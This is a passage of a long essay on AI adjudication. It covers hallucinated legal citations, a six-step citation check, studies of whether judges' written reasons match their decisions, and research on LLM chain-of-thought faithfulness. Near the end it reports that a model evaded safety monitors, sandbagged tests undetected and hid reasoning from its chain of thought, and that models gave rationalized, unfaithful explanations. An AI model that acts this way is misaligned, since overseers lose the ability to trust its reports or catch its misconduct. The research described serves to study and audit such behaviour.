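The usual figure for error rates comes from Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, who in 2024 tested three commercial tools that search legal databases before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. That figure includes answers that misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support them, as well as invented cases. The products appear to have improved since, judging by Charlotin's falling numbers. But in *Farris* (2026), where a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit warned that even tools from trusted providers carry the risk of hallucination.

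*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models could search a collection of Polish procurement law. They scored satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the judgment-writing part, and their weaknesses included citing legal provisions incorrectly. Later models may well do better.

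Even a low error rate matters in a long opinion. If a tool gets one citation in 50 wrong and the errors are independent, an opinion with 30 citations has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of containing at least one error. Checking only a sample of the citations would often miss the error, so a court has to check every one.

### A verification procedure

The check can run as follows for each draft:

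1. Extract every citation, together with the words quoted from it and the proposition that it is supposed to support.
2. Look up the volume and page, or the case number, and confirm that the name, court and date match. If they don't, search by name. If that fails too, mark the citation "not found" and stop.
3. Search the decision for the quoted words, and note whether the court wrote them or was quoting someone else.
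4. Read the passage in context and decide whether it supports the proposition.
5. Check whether a later decision, amendment or repeal had changed the law by the date that matters in the case.
6. Log the result of each step, with the passage relied on, the date of the check and the name of the person or program that did it.

If a citation fails, the writer also has to reconsider the statement that rested on it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), lawyers in Oregon deleted their fake cases but left the statements of law in place, which the judge called a cover-up.

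In *Daghra v. Hinkley* (2026), an immigration detainee challenged the constitutionality of a regulation that kept him locked up after a judge had granted him bond. The government's lawyers replied that section 1226(e) of the immigration statute bars challenges that "ask the court to reweigh the evidence underlying a bond decision", citing *Taylor v. Hott*, 724 F. App'x 387, 392 (6th Cir. 2018). Reason's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026) reproduces what Judge Hala Jarbou found when she checked the citation.

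Step 1 yields a case, a quotation, a statute and a proposition. In step 2, the citation fails because page 387 of volume 724 is in *Atkins v. CGI*, a commercial arbitration decision that begins on page 383, and Jarbou could find no Sixth Circuit case called *Taylor v. Hott*. In step 3, she searched all federal cases for the quoted words and did not find them, although the statute does exist.

Suppose the government's lawyers replace *Taylor* with *Demore v. Kim* (2003) and quote its language that "no court may set aside" a decision on bond. The case is real, contains those words and remains good law, so the citation passes steps 2, 3 and 5. It fails step 4 because the Supreme Court was quoting section 1226(e), and went on to hold that the section did not prevent a detainee from challenging his detention without bail as unconstitutional. *Demore* therefore helps the detainee in this case,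 who was also making a constitutional challenge.

Conventional software does steps 1, 2, 3 and 6 reliably, with some exceptions. It can miss an informal reference such as "the ruling last spring". A database may lack an unpublished or foreign decision, so a person should search for any decision the software can't find before anyone alleges fabrication. A careless search can also make a fake case look real. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, carried a warning that judges sometimes cite hallucinated cases in full in their own judgments. A search for the case name will then find those judgments, so the program has to retrieve the cited decision itself.

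Step 5 is partly reliable. Under De Martim's rule for legislation, a norm is in force at a given time only if, by then, a recognized legal act had put it in force and no later act had ended, suspended or altered it. A program can apply this rule to a dated record of such acts. But a later law sometimes displaces an earlier one without mentioning it, and he would have the program refer these cases to a person. Courts can also overrule a case in part. *Loper Bright* ended deference under *Chevron* but left standing the results courts had reached by using it, so a reader can't tell from a red flag on *Chevron* which uses of it are wrong.

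Step 4 needs judgment, and it is the step where an AI adjudicator most needs an outside check. De Martim gives the example of an item in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution that refers to religious entities and temples, including their charitable organizations. The phrase has no legal effect on its own, but it becomes a ban on taxing these bodies when read with the article's opening words and an intermediate item. A program that matched only the phrase could cite it for almost any claim about religion.

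A second LLM could take on step 4, as it can read every cited case in minutes. In the Polish study, though, LLMs also graded the written judgments, and their marks often diverged from those of the official examiners. The paper also cites surveys that found that such graders favour longer answers and change their scores with the wording of the instructions. An LLM is therefore useful for finding the relevant passage and raising doubts, but a person should read the passage before the court relies on it. The test with planted errors would work for both, using citations like the one to *Demore*. (Software that checks formal inferences doesn't help, since it takes the cited rule as given.)

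### What a verified citation leaves open

Wingate defended his first order by claiming "that the hallucinated claims had no bearing on [his] reasoning", according to the Fifth Circuit opinion quoted in PJ Media's hostile commentary, *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026). The appeal judges objected that he never explained why he had included irrelevant material, or why the order was justified without it.

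If Wingate was right, part of his stated reasons had nothing to do with his decision. The order would have passed the check if his clerk had gone through the six steps and replaced every fabrication with real declarations and cases, but the new material might have had just as little bearing on why he blocked the law.

An LLM can routinely produce this kind of order by settling on a result and then searching a database for genuine cases that support it. On damages for a victim who cannot feel her loss, it could cite the New York ruling against compensation or the French and German rulings in favour. Verifying citations protects the parties by limiting the model to answers that some authority supports. But comparing the ruling with the law reports cannot show whether that authority influenced the result, which is a question about faithfulness.

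The one use of false citations has been to show that nobody had read the draft. Better tools will remove that evidence without making anyone read more carefully. If Perplexity had given Wingate's clerk accurate names and real cases, the state's lawyers would have had no reason to ask whether anyone had reviewed the order before the court published it.

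## Whether written reasons constrain human judges

Long before Judge Wingate's clerk used Perplexity, critics, including some judges, accused judges of publishing reasons that had not led them to their decisions. In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote that after studying a hard case he waited for a hunch, then worked out the reasoning to justify it to himself and his critics. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges in general, like other people, start from a conclusion and then look for premises that support it.

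Hutcheson and Frank are usually counted among the legal realists, who thought that legal rules explain less of what courts do than lawyers suppose. They rejected the view that well-trained judges given the same facts and law would reach the same verdict. Psyche's *A lawyer's view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom* describes that view as widespread in the nineteenth century.

If the realists were even partly right, it would be unfair to fault an AI adjudicator for falling short of an ideal that human judges don't meet either. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews the research on how judges decide and concludes that they are excellent decision-makers on the whole but rely heavily on intuition. Some American immigration judges grant asylum in a high share of cases while others almost never do, so the result depends on which judge hears the case.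 In one study, plaintiffs who alleged racial harassment won 42.2% of the time before African-American judges and 20.6% before white judges. Rachlinski and Wistrich also warn that researchers tend to look for failings, and that no study gives a usable estimate of how many cases bias affects.

### Sincerity and reticence

Legal scholars disagree about whether a judge does anything wrong if she decides on a hunch and then writes reasons for it. David Shapiro, in *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987), argued that she must not misstate her grounds, because reasons restrain a judge only if people can criticize the ones she acted on. Micah Schwartzman, in *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), based the duty on the need for courts to justify their decisions to the people bound by them. He thought a judge should publish reasons she believes are legally sufficient.

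Schwartzman's duty of sincerity is easier to meet than a duty to give faithful reasons. The licensing officer with a grudge would meet it if she honestly believed that the street had enough bars, and Shapiro's critics would still not learn about her brother. The duty is also hard to apply to an LLM, since nobody knows whether it believes anything.

Other scholars defend judicial reticence. Scott Idleman argued in 1995 that judges may weigh candour against other values, such as public confidence in the courts. *Within the Sound of Silence* (2025) argues that silence can sometimes prompt democratic debate better than reasons can. It cites the US Supreme Court's unexplained refusal in October 2014 to hear appeals from states whose bans on same-sex marriage lower courts had struck down. The Court ruled on the constitutionality of such bans the following June.

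This debate mostly assumes that judges know why they decided as they did. Experimenters can compare the factors that influenced a group of judges' decisions with the reasons those judges wrote, although they can't observe a judge's thinking directly.

### What judges left out

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, slightly altered for the experiment. The briefs concerned one simple point of law. The researchers independently varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. The precedent made no detectable difference, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the irrelevant facts. The rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percentage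 points. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, policy and other legal considerations, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

Spamann and Klöhn's experiment included only 32 judges. If half of them saw each defendant, the gap is about seven judges in sixteen, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 15 to 75 percentage points. The experiment also compared groups, so it can't show which judges were swayed, and nobody could disprove an individual judge's claim that she would have ruled the same way for the other defendant.

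But a larger, preregistered experiment didn't find the same thing. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann 2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case, and found no evidence that sympathy mattered and at best weak evidence that the law did. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn 2024) does report a strong link with sympathy among 31 federal judges, but its design is so close to that of the 2016 experiment that this may not be independent evidence. Its 91 law students followed the law and ignored sympathy, so students are a poor substitute for judges. It is therefore uncertain how often sympathy sways federal judges, though the 2016 opinions show that it can do so with little sign of it in their written reasons.

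Judges also leave proper influences out of their written reasons. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis of a judgment, and in its view only a small set of "Guiding Cases", which it selects and edits, should guide other courts. In surveys, most Chinese judges have said that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their decisions. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave 48 of them up to an hour to decide an appeal based on a case from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. Each judge received one of three precedents at random. When the precedent strongly favoured the defendant, 60% of the judges reversed his conviction, compared with 14% and 18% for the two weak precedents.

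The judges spent 13% of their time reading the precedent and 4% reading statutes. Although 68% of them turned to the precedent first, only 29% mentioned it in their reasons.

These judges' opinions gave a backwards picture of what influenced their decisions. The American judges wrote about a precedent that made no detectable difference, while most of the Chinese judges didn't mention the precedent they were given, although a strong one made a large difference. The Chinese result suggests that the American precedent had so little effect because it was weak. The two weak precedents in China led to almost the same rate of reversal even though they pointed in opposite directions. China's rule against citing cases seems to have changed what judges write more than what they read. A rule that forbade an AI adjudicator to mention postcodes would have the same weakness, because the adjudicator could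 still use them in its decisions.

### Writing before deciding

Judges sometimes report that an opinion "won't write", meaning that a conclusion seemed sound until they tried to justify it on paper and couldn't. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, observed that reasoning can seem sound in the head but "half-baked when written down" (quoted in Liu 2016). Liu's dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tests whether writing before they decide has this effect on Chinese judges.

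In one of the cases Liu gave judges, a poor man hit another man with his motorcycle while taking his wife to hospital after her waters broke. The victim spent 56 days in hospital and lost more income than the rider could easily pay. Tort law required full compensation, but a sympathetic judge might award less. Liu randomly assigned some judges to decide on one page of a website and give reasons on the next. The others had to write their reasons before they could open the decision page.

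Of the 44 judges who decided first, 14 (32%) awarded full compensation, compared with 24 (65%) of the 37 who wrote their reasons first. The average award was about 138,000 yuan among those who decided first and 183,000 among those who wrote first. Both groups wrote reasons, so the order made the difference. Judges who decided first were also more confident in their decisions (69% against 56%). Liu takes this as a sign that they had convinced themselves of a result they had already chosen.

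The judges were attending a class on academic writing in Zhejiang province, so they may have been more comfortable with writing than most of their colleagues. The experiment also counts a decision as better if it follows the rule. Someone who thinks the rider deserved mercy could say writing only made the judges harsher.

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) gave some Chinese judges information designed to make them dislike the defendant. The information affected them significantly less if they had to write their reasons before deciding. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having to stop and think.

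In *With no reason*, Zamir proposes letting civil litigants agree, with the court's approval, to a ruling without reasons, which he argues would ease the burden on courts. A compulsory pause before the judge records an outcome might preserve some of what the parties give up, but they would still have no written reasons to use in an appeal.

Writing first can stop a judge only if she fails to find an argument for the result she wants, and many kinds of argument are available to her. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, examined how Chinese judges justified decisions that an improper factor had influenced. The judges interpreted legal standards and concepts strategically, finessed the question of which law applied, inferred or denied causation and foreseeability, and drew different conclusions from the facts. A judge who wanted to spare the motorcyclist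 could decide, through what would look like ordinary legal work, that the emergency excused him, that an old injury had prolonged the hospital stay, or that the victim had overstated his income.

Writing down reasons may not reduce some biases at all. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, compared reason-giving with cost-benefit analysis, in which the decision-maker quantifies a policy's costs and benefits. They tested both on a nationally representative sample of citizens and looked at three biases: favouring policies from one's own party, taking more risks to avoid a loss than to make an equivalent gain, and giving too little attention to the size of a cost or benefit.

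Giving reasons barely reduced the effect of party loyalty. Cost-benefit analysis did reduce it, apparently because people tried to do the analysis, whether or not they did it correctly. Giving reasons helped people pay attention to size. For gains and losses, cost-benefit analysis did relatively little unless people also gave reasons. Chen and Libgober suggest that reason-giving is weaker against a bias that distorts how people evaluate evidence. That seems plausible, since someone whose party loyalty already affects how she reads the evidence will presumably write reasons with the same bias. But the participants were ordinary citizens doing a short exercise, and they may be a poor guide to officials, just as law students may be a poor guide to judges.

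Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, ran four preregistered experiments on hard cases, in which a legal rule conflicts with fairness. They tested whether having to give reasons makes people less willing to depart from the rule. They also tested whether one departure leads to others. For example, if a court excuses a late claim because the claimant was in a coma, the next judge might excuse someone who simply forgot, and having to write reasons might make that more or less likely. They tested the reverse too, whether a strict ruling in an easy case makes people stricter in a hard one.

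*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compares people with LLMs and indicates that precedents and requirements to give reasons affect what people decide. If giving reasons makes judges more likely to follow the rule, as it did in Liu's motorcycle case, a duty to give them favours the party with the strict law on its side over the one who has only fairness to rely on.

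### Readers who can reverse

Liu's dissertation also tests whether an audience matters. He told some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions anonymously in a writing class, and this made no difference. Only 52 judges finished that experiment, too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect. The students also had no power over the judges, and Liu thinks the prospect of being discussed may have been too mild to influence them.

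Readers seem to influence a decision-maker more when they can do something about a bad decision. The law professor Edward Stiglitz tested this in experiments for his book *The Reasoning State*. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, people who had to give reasons kept closer to the law, particularly when told that their reasons were subject to review. Rachlinski and Wistrich find that judges even overreact to the prospect of appellate review.

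The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from US government contracts. Officials had to give reasons for awarding certain contracts without competition, but only if the contracts were worth more than a statutory threshold. *Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz 2025) used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in awards above the threshold with changes in awards below it. It found that the duty substantially increased the probability that officials held a competition, which was the statute's aim. The duty may also have reduced the number of contracts awarded. Sophisticated parties sorted themselves around the threshold, presumably by keeping contracts below it to avoid the duty.

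This duty applied only if the official chose not to hold a competition, so it added work to the choice that Congress disliked. A judge usually has to write whichever side wins, so her duty to give reasons doesn't add work to only one outcome, though it may add more to the outcome that is harder to defend. An official with an LLM would hardly notice the extra work. She would still face the risk that someone reads her explanation and objects, and how much that restrains her depends on who the reader is and whether he has time.

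### Judges who have an AI write for them

In another experiment in his 2018 article, Liu had judges delegate the writing of their reasons, much as judges leave opinions to their law clerks, and found that delegation reinforced their biases. One likely explanation is that a judge who delegates the writing receives a competent defence of what she already thought, without discovering that she could not have justified it in writing herself.

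The three judges who told Wu that they decide first and have AI draft afterwards are in much the same position. Their method leaves the decision to the judge, but if Liu's results carry over to AI, it controls bias poorly, because it combines deciding first with having someone else do the writing. It also confirms Pasquale and Malgieri's worry about drafting tools that spare a judge the struggle to write. An LLM may be worse than a clerk here, because a clerk who can't justify the result can tell the judge so, whereas an LLM asked for a justification will nearly always produce one.

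Liu's result doesn't count against every use of AI drafts. Suppose a judge dislikes a litigant, perhaps because he was rude at a hearing. If she reads a draft based only on the papers before she makes up her mind, it might correct her bias instead of reinforcing it. But she might then adopt the draft's errors, as the Los Angeles district attorney worries.

A court could guard against both problems by having the judge write brief notes before she decides the case or sees a draft. She would state the main issue and the evidence that settles it in a few sentences, record the outcome, and only then let the software expand her notes. Adding ten minutes of the referee's own writing to Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals would bring each ruling to about fifteen minutes, a twelfth of the present time. The notes would also preserve the judge's reasons from before the software supplied better ones,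 so a court that suspected a rationalization could compare her notes with the final ruling.

Short notes may constrain decisions less than the reasons that Liu's judges wrote. An agency could test this by giving its referees invented files, some with details that make the claimant unlikeable, and having some referees write their notes before recording the outcome and others after. It would need roughly 400 rulings in each group to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. The largest experiment on judges described here had fewer than 100 in all, but a state that decides thousands of appeals a year could collect enough.

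## Whether an AI's stated reasons show how it decided

Spamann and Klöhn had to compare groups of judges, because a judge who has decided a case can't decide it afresh with a different defendant. An LLM can do this, and researchers can also delete part of its reasoning or record its internal activity as it writes. They still disagree about how to tell whether its stated reasons produced the outcome.

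### Faithful, plausible and monitorable

A common definition, from a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, calls a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning, as *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* summarizes it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set two conditions for each written step. The model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, must encode the step's content, and that encoding must help cause the output.

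In the housing-allowance example, the LLM wrote that the claimant's income was too irregular. Its activations probably encode the irregular income, since the fact is in the file. The stated reason is faithful only if that fact also made the model more likely to refuse.

Reasons are plausible if a reader finds them convincing, which a rationalization can easily be. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable if a particular monitor, human or software, detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common answer. A chain of thought that mentions the claimant's postcode in passing may misdescribe how the model decided but still alert an auditor looking for postcodes. Conversely, a faithful chain of thought doesn't help an auditor who can't follow it.

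It also matters which text people read. An AI company may publish a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, and Li and colleagues warn that a summary can omit the hesitations and corrections that a monitor needs. A final explanation for users may differ even more from the raw chain of thought, because it is meant to be clear or persuasive. Most researchers test the raw chain of thought, but the parties to a case would normally see only the published reasons, which are the last and most polished version.

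### Planting a cue

Testers can add a cue that shouldn't affect the outcome and check whether the model's stated reasons cite it as a factor when it does. Suppose they give a model 100 benefit claims, then the same claims with a note that a senior official expects the claim to fail. The outcome changes in 30 cases, and in 6 of those the model's reasons cite the official's view as a factor. The acknowledgement rate is 6/30, or 20%. It excludes the other 70 cases because the cue didn't change their outcomes.

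Miles Turpin and colleagues made this test famous in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions containing cues, such as a remark that the user favoured one answer, or worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). Across 13 tasks the cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that write a long chain of thought before answering. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged such cues 39% of the time.

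These rates depend on what counts as an admission. In the benefit example, suppose nine more sets of reasons mention the official's view without saying that it mattered. A program that searches for the word "official" would report 15 out of 30, or 50%, for the same model and text. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared a word search, a word search backed by an LLM, and a separate LLM judge. Young concluded that faithfulness, as researchers now report it, is not an objective property of a model.

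A few of the 30 outcomes might have changed even without the cue, because LLMs can give different answers to the same file. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that testers should not treat a single run as proof either way.

Even if the written reasons never mention the cue, they may still show how the model decided. The official's remark might lead the model to look harder for defects in the claim, find a real one, and refuse the claim because of it. The remark would then have influenced the decision through the written reasons, even though they don't mention the official. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) found that unmentioned hints can change an answer through the chain of thought. They conclude that failing to mention a hint does not by itself prove a chain of thought unfaithful. A court might still call such a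 decision biased because the remark prompted the closer search, just as an inspection would be biased if the inspector searched only one landlord's flats.

The test is also becoming less useful, because crude cues seldom sway newer models. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". It is good for litigants if a model ignores a planted remark, but this doesn't show that the model also ignores a surname, which looks like an ordinary part of the file.

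### Editing the reasoning

A second approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step at a time and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer drops. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, erase the information in a step from the model's parameters, since a model could still recall a step deleted only from the text.

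Testers compare p(*y* | *x*, *c*) with p(*y* | *x*, *c*′), where *x* is the file, *c* is the chain of thought, *c*′ is the edited chain and *y* is the outcome. Suppose the probability of refusing the housing claim is 0.95, and testers change only "her income varies from month to month" to "her income is steady". If the probability falls to 0.30, the step mattered. If it stays at 0.94, the model may not have used the step, or it may have had a second ground that was enough by itself, as with the family whose assets were too high and who also owned a home. The edit may also conflict with the rest of the file, as a changed postcode can.

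These difficulties can reverse a result. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), Jinghan Jia, Joe Benton and Eric Easley compared two models on questions with planted hints, where they had independent grounds for calling one model more faithful. One of their measures, how much the answers changed when they removed the chain of thought, ranked the two models in the wrong order. One possible explanation is that a capable model can repeat its reasoning without writing it down, even when the chain of thought had reported that reasoning faithfully.

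### Answers that come before the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, instead looked inside the models, testing DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set mostly tests general knowledge that a model can recall, and the other contains graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions that take several steps to work out.

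The researchers tried to determine the model's final answer in three ways at successive points in its chain of thought. They trained a probe, a small program, to predict the answer from the model's activations. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. Finally, they had a second LLM read the text so far and report whether the model had committed to an answer.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the LLM that read the text was far less accurate. When asked about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% before the first word. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence started above 90% and stayed there.

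The researchers measured the gap between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the text reader's did as the reasoning went on. A gap near zero means the text revealed the answer about as quickly as the activations came to hold it. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may have been for show as well.

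Apparent changes of mind were mostly real. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked about twice as often in responses where the probe was less confident. In one response, the model began with the answer an old version of the programming language Python would give. It then took into account that the question specified Python 3, and the probe's prediction switched at about the same point.

A model that reaches its answer early may still give its real reason afterwards. A judge who sees at once that a claim is out of time, and then takes a page to explain why, has still decided it on the time limit. Boppana and colleagues measured when the answer appeared, which doesn't show whether the reason the model later wrote was false. For many recall questions, though, their result does rule out that writing the reasons led the model to the answer. The hope that giving reasons will discipline an AI adjudicator,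 as writing first seems to have disciplined Liu's judges, depends on the writing leading to the answer.

### Testing the tests

All these methods estimate something nobody can observe directly. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, found a way to check them by building tasks in which the output reveals how the model must have reached it. In a legal version, testers might add a calendar with a non-existent public holiday to the file and ask for a filing deadline. If the model's answer is late by exactly the day the false holiday would add, it must have used the calendar. Testers could then confidently label a chain of thought unfaithful if it claims to have counted ordinary working days.

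They labelled 3,066 chains of thought from 10 models on 13 tasks and ran the leading faithfulness measures on them. Most did little better than chance. The best measure for whole chains of thought scored 0.70, which means it rates a random faithful chain higher than a random unfaithful one 70% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. A different measure was best for single steps, with a score of 0.59, but it did not work well on whole chains, nor did the best whole-chain measure work well on single steps. The measures also did worse on longer chains of thought, which is a bad sign for auditing judgments.

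*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, concludes that existing measures capture different facets of faithfulness and that researchers should not treat them as interchangeable. Human evaluation cannot replace these measures because, according to *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), it would work only if people could tell from a chain of thought whether it matches the model's internal reasoning. An appeal judge who reads an AI's ruling also cannot tell from the text whether the stated reasons match how the AI decided.

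So an agency that reports an acknowledgement rate of 20%, or even 80%, tells the public rather little. If the measures can't reliably recognize faithful reasoning, their low scores are also weak evidence that most reasoning is unfaithful. This problem affects the planted-cue results less than the others, because the testers in those studies know what changed the answer.

### Predicting the next decision

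Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. Other LLMs then predicted the model's decision in a similar case, usually one that differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it.

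Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right in 80 of 100 cases without the explanation and in 86 with it, the explanation has corrected 6 of 20 errors, and the score is 30%. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to about 37%. The conclusion was the same when the chain of thought replaced the explanation meant for users.

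This is the best evidence that LLMs' explanations are informative. An explanation that removes a third of an applicant's wrong guesses would help her decide what to change before she reapplies, though two-thirds would remain.

The evidence for self-knowledge is weaker. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Averaged by model family, models' own explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the substitutes. Most of the benefit therefore came from something an outsider could supply by looking at the answer and suggesting a sensible reason for it, as a competent rationalizer would. But the advantage of self-explanation was consistent, even against stronger models, which suggests that some of the content draws on self-knowledge.

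Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The stated principle was respectable, but reading it would not have revealed that the victims' sex affected the choice. Discrimination lawyers use a similar test when they compare the treatment of two people who differ only in sex.

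This example isn't typical of the whole study. When models predicted people's incomes, for instance, changes to education and occupation were more likely than other changes to make an explanation misleading, but changes to race, sex or age were not. The researchers think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most important facts, and are not usually hiding a bias. But explanations were least useful on the moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

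*From Plausible to Actionable* questions whether LLMs examine themselves at all, and adds that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers less accurate. A duty to give reasons might therefore make an AI adjudicator's decisions worse while leaving its explanations unreliable.

### What a monitor can detect

An overseer may not need a faithful account of an AI's reasoning if she can still catch its bad decisions. Li and colleagues show that success at catching them is poor evidence that the account is faithful. They told a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and it chose that answer on 112 of 398 questions. In a small selected set, 73% of its chains of thought mentioned the expert. A monitor correctly identified whether the endorsement had changed the answer in all 22 cases it received, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did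 equally well. Seven attempts to find where in the model the endorsement acted failed, so even the chains of thought that mentioned the expert may not describe how the endorsement affected the answer.

In their other experiment, the same model analysed computer code for security flaws. Three OpenAI models, given the reference answer, then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. They matched the human labels in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. Across analyses by three models, the panel marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one that blamed a flaw on a mechanism that doesn't exist. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well. The samples are small, and Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors. Still, if an agency had one LLM write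 rulings and another approve them, the second could also accept reasoning that is coherent but wrong.

Companies now rely on monitors to catch misconduct by their own models, but the chains of thought those monitors read may be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability decreased between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which was OpenAI's most capable model when released in September 2026. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

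OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that overall Astra breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor. It also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Nobody would instruct an AI adjudicator to deceive its auditors, but a vendor might well train it to write rulings without embarrassing remarks. A model with better control over its chain of thought could learn to leave such remarks out of its reasoning as well as its rulings.

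Future designs could remove more of the written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used "looped" processing in Astra, in which a model passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about competitors, who might extend the technique until people could no longer read the reasoning at all.

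### Passages that drove a classifier

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, accurately describing how a decision was made yet making no sense to a lawyer. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a language model called LEGAL-BERT to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The model reads a case and outputs a prediction without written reasons. Its accuracy was moderate (an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect).

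The researchers used two techniques to extract the passages that drove each prediction. If the extracted passages drove the prediction, the model should predict much the same from those passages alone and be less confident without them. One technique, MaRC, scored 0.61 on the first check and 0.78 on the second. The other, ISR, scored 0.28 and 0.62. Passages picked at random scored 0.25 and 0.45.

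A legal expert read the passages from ten cases under Articles 6 and 8 and judged whether they supported a violation and were enough to establish one. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. From a Russian eviction case, ISR extracted fragments such as "the neighbours . 11 . on 5" and "agreement . 7 . on". A second expert had picked out whole paragraphs from the same cases that described the events in order.

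The fragments may show that the model relied on names, dates and paragraph numbers that happen to accompany violations, in which case it decided on grounds that no court could accept. Or the techniques may have cut a meaningful passage in the wrong place, since the expert noticed that key words sometimes stood just outside the extract. A further test of faithfulness ranked the techniques differently, which is a reason for some caution about the first explanation. Ten cases and an older kind of model are also a narrow basis for conclusions about LLMs.

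If the first explanation is right even some of the time, a court can't solve the problem by publishing the operative reasons instead of the stated ones. A judgment made of such fragments would immediately fail Article 6, though it would still help the losing party, for much the same reason that the junior officer's notes helped Mavis Baker.

### Which legal questions need written reasoning

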